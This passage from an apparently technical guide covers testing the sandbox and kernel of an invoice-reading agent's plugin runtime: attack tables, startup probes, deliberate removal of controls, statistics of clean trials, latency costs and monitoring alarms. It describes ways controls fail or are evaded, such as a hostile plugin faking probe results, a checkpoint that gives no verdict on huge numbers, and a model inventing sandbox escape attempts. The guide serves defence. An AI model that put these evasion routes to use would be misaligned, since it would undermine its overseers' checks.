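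| Other plugins' data | Read the marked file, then ask the kernel for another plugin's `page-3` | "No such file", then "unknown reference" | The marker is absent from the output | Plugins share a folder, or the kernel looks up references across all plugins |
| Oversized message | Send 1 GB without a line break | The kernel stops reading at 64 KiB and ends the plugin | The kernel's memory use stays level | The kernel measures a message only after the line break |
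| Repeated request | Send the proposal for task `t-81` three times | The same answer each time | One payable and one commit record | The kernel treats a retry as new work |
| Resource exhaustion | Fill the scratch folder, then keep starting processes | Quota and process-limit errors | The kernel still writes records during the attempt | A limit is missing or covers only single files |
| Crash in mid-request | Kill the kernel after the commit but before the reply, then retry | "Committed", after the restart | One payable and one matching record | The kernel saves the change and its record separately |

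The tester should repeat the crash at other moments, as Jia and colleagues did with Logos. For external actions such as payments, Omi's rules show what to expect after a restart. An operation becomes "failed" if the runtime had prepared but not sent it, and "outcome unknown" if the runtime had already sent it. The runtime never automatically retries a write that is unsafe to repeat.

If the agent has long-term memory, the tests should also include an attempt to write directly into it through a tool call. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tests whether this is possible.

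### Probes at start-up

An operating system update or a changed setting can remove a protection that worked during testing. A few of the attempts should therefore run again every time the plugin starts. OpenParallax does this for the process that runs its model loop. Once the sandbox is in place, the process tries several things that should fail, which OpenParallax's *Canary Probe Verification* lists by platform:

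| Platform | Read a protected file | Write to `/tmp` | Start a program | Connect to an outside server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| macOS | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Windows | Skipped | Skipped | Yes | Skipped |

OpenParallax reports `verified: true` if the sandbox blocked at least one probe and none got through, ignoring skipped probes. On Windows, one blocked attempt to start a program is therefore enough, even though the sandbox there doesn't restrict file or network access. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. Under that rule, the Windows result would support the claim that the process can't start programs, but no claim about leaks.

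OpenParallax's documentation is inconsistent about whether the agent starts when a probe gets through the sandbox. According to *Process Model*, the agent refuses to start in that case, but starts with a warning if the machine has no sandbox mechanism at all. *Sandbox* states that sandboxing never prevents the agent from starting. Starting without isolation is deliberate because, according to *Process Isolation*, refusing to start would make the program unusable on older systems, in development containers and on Windows.

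On such a machine, the warning may be the only sign that the isolation is missing, so it has to be accurate and somebody has to see it. A `verified: true` result that ignores skipped probes doesn't reliably provide that warning. Continuing without a sandbox is easier to defend for OpenParallax than for a plugin runtime, because OpenParallax's agent process is the project's own code and its tool calls still go through separate checks. An unsandboxed third-party plugin can bypass the kernel's checks. The sample code in OpenParallax's *Sandbox Quick Start* exits when no sandbox is available, and a plugin runtime should do the same.

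Something other than the sandbox can also block a probe. On Linux, OpenParallax tries to read `/etc/shadow`, the file of password hashes, which ordinary users normally can't read even without a sandbox. A better target is a file that the plugin's account could read if the sandbox were off. Similarly, a connection can fail because the machine is offline. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for computer-using agents, rules this out by checking before a run that the permitted model server is reachable and, where a suitable test server exists, that a forbidden one is not. It aborts the run if any check fails.

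The plugin can't run these probes itself, since a hostile one would falsely report success. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, a tool that lists what a program inside a sandbox can reach, similarly doesn't protect against an agent that rewrites its report. The kernel can instead start a small trusted launcher in the plugin's sandbox. The launcher runs the probes, reports the results to the kernel and replaces itself with the plugin only after the kernel allows it.

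More inventive escape attempts belong in testing before release. claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* describes 18 fixed checks on a sandbox for Claude Code, including checks for inherited tokens and leftover sockets. If all 18 pass, the model invents ten further escape attempts. These may find gaps nobody thought of, but they change from run to run. An inconclusive attempt doesn't make the command fail, so a person has to follow it up.

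### Removing a control on purpose

A broken test can pass whether or not the sandbox works. To check for this, the tester removes one control, confirms that the matching test fails, and puts the control back. For example, without `clean_env = true` in the Sandlock profile, the credentials test should find the fake key and fail. If it still passes, the test is broken.

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, examined a program that checks evidence for claims about AI agents. The program had 112 statements that could reject bad evidence. Hill deleted them one at a time and ran the tests after each deletion. The tests failed for only 37 of the deletions.

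Hill then fixed four known defects and added a test case for each. The score became 39 of 119, because the fixes had added seven refusals, most of them untested. Writing a test for each refusal whose deletion had gone unnoticed raised the score to 112 of 119. Hill points out that this gain was largely guaranteed, since the new tests targeted the same statements that the measurement deletes. The results also come from one developer measuring one program. Still, a kernel's developers can easily apply the method to every refusal in their code.

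Two of Hill's runs also gave misleading results. One gave a perfect score because some tests were already failing before any deletions, and the script counted each failure as a deletion noticed. In the other, all 16 tampered files seemed to be refused, but the program had never started, and the script counted any error as a refusal. A test should therefore check for the exact response, such as `capability_denied`, and the honest proposal has to succeed in the same run.

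A faulty check can go unnoticed among working ones. *Text2NGAC* (2026), a system that extracts access-control policies from text, had one check that missed every unsupported permission its developers planted. After they repaired the check, it caught them all.

The tests should also compare the stored proposal with the original field by field, because the kernel's answers can stay the same even when a field is lost. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) planted faults in Oathpost, a system Shaw built to check agents' tool calls at four places. One fault removed the arguments from a request before the policy check. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision was the same without them, and only a comparison with the original request revealed the loss. Suppose the kernel dropped the `currency` field and assumed euros. Every test with a euro invoice would pass, but the first dollar invoice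 would go into the ledger as euros.

Deleting controls can't reveal a check that nobody wrote. One of the four forgeries Hill found by hand exploited such a gap. The list of attempts should therefore start from what the boundary has to protect, not from the checks already in the code.

### What 300 clean trials are worth

Suppose the company makes 300 independent random attempts and none gets through. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that the result hasn't ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level:

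(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is close to 1%. For any large number of clean trials *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), writing about rare drug reactions, explain that after no events in *n* patients, three events in another *n* would still be quite possible. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 clean trials.

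The rule works well for accidents. If the tester kills the kernel at 300 random moments and never finds a duplicate payable, the chance that a crash creates a duplicate is probably below 1%, as long as real crashes happen at similar moments.

The binomial model doesn't work for attackers. According to *Statistics for Business*, it requires independent trials with a constant probability of success, but an attacker looks for one input that works and then uses it every time. Sending the same forbidden request 300 times to a check that always gives the same answer counts as only one trial.

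Shaw found that one of Oathpost's four checkpoints, a hook for coding agents, couldn't process whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) or more. When given one, by default it issued no verdict, counted a gap in the evidence and left the decision to the coding agent's own permission system. Random invoice totals would almost never be that large, but an attacker needs to write such a number only once. Oathpost's 186 existing test cases had missed the fault. Shaw generated 1,360 more around values known to cause trouble, and five of those cases exposed it.

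The company should concentrate on edge cases, such as a message one byte over the limit, a negative total, or a request sent just as its capability expires. It should also break the checks, for instance by disconnecting the permission store, and confirm that the kernel refuses every request until the store is reconnected.

### Measuring the cost

Three measurements cover most of the performance overhead. Start-up time runs from launching the sandbox to the plugin's first valid reply, including the probes. The added delay per request is the difference in response time between a request that goes through all the checks and the same request sent to a stub that answers immediately. Throughput is the number of tasks completed per minute when several plugins are busy.

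Shaw's method for measuring delay is a good one to follow. Each run began with 40 warm-up calls per checkpoint, then went through the cases and checkpoints in shuffled order so that none benefited from its position.

Suppose a plugin makes 40 kernel requests per task, one after another, and its sandbox takes 300 ms to start. The first delay in this table is an assumption, and the others are published medians. The last column assumes that the kernel handles one request at a time and that the plugins are already running.

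| Delay per request | Delay for 40 requests | With start-up | Most tasks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms (assumed) | 0.08 s | 0.38 s | 750 |
| 39.5 ms (Oathpost's fastest checkpoint) | 1.6 s | 1.9 s | 38 |
| 91.8 ms (Oathpost's slowest) | 3.7 s | 4.0 s | 16 |
| 1,947 ms (OpenParallax's classifier) | 78 s | 78 s | Fewer than 1 |

At 200 tasks a day, Oathpost's slowest checkpoint would add about 12 minutes of delay per day, and OpenParallax's classifier would add more than four hours. Fokou attributes most of the classifier's delay to how the program loads it and expects a large improvement. OpenParallax's fixed rules take less than a millisecond, and most plugin requests need this kind of check.

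The median doesn't measure how slow the slowest requests are. If one request in 100 is slow, a task with 40 requests has a 33% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33. The company should therefore also set a limit for the 99th percentile, the delay that only one request in 100 exceeds.

Overhead percentages are hard to transfer between systems because they depend on how long the task itself takes. An 80 ms delay adds 4% to a two-second task and 80% to one that takes 100 ms. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites an overhead of under 30% on most queries for IsolateGPT, which isolates third-party apps from each other. If the delay is too long, skipping checks should not be an option, and the first remedy is to combine requests, for example by letting the plugin ask for ten pages at once.

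### Warning signs in operation

The kernel should count refusals by plugin and type. A rise in schema errors after an update usually means a bug. A single `capability_denied` for a bank account needs attention the same day, because the invoice reader never makes that request when it is working as intended. If refusals suddenly stop, the check or the counter may have failed. To detect this, the company can have a test plugin send one forbidden request every morning and set an alarm to go off if the refusal doesn't appear in the log.

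Ledger changes with no matching record are harder to spot, because the rows can look normal. A nightly job can find them by rebuilding the ledger from the records and comparing it with the real one. If the real ledger has a payable that the rebuilt one lacks, either something bypassed the kernel or the kernel has a bug.

The provider's bill is a useful independent check on model calls. Suppose the kernel recorded 41.2 million tokens in November and the provider billed 43.0 million. Calls made around midnight on the last day or interrupted by a crash may explain part of the difference. If they don't explain all of it, somebody may be using the key outside the kernel. The runtime needs its own key for this comparison, or the bill will include other programs' calls. The bill also won't include calls that a plugin made with an attacker's key.

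Records should have consecutive numbers. If record 88,103 follows 88,101, somebody may have deleted record 88,102. The kernel should assign each number in the same transaction that stores the record, so that a crash can't leave a gap that looks like a deletion. Deleting records from the end of the log leaves no gap, so the nightly job also has to compare the latest number and hash with the copy held elsewhere.

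### Acceptance checklist

The company can put the invoice reader into service once it can confirm all of the following:

- The sandbox and kernel stopped all twelve attempts on a machine with the same operating system version and settings as the real one.
- The honest proposal for invoice 4812 went through in the same run.
- Somebody removed each control in turn and saw the right test fail.
- The plugin doesn't start if a probe gets through or a required probe can't run.
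- The kernel refuses requests when one of its own checks breaks.
- Nobody counted a skipped or inconclusive test as a success.
- Start-up time, the 99th-percentile delay and throughput are within limits that the company set before measuring.
- A named person receives the alarms and has explained every difference between the records, the ledger and the provider's bill during a trial period.
- The tests run again after every update to the plugin, the kernel, the sandbox or the operating system.
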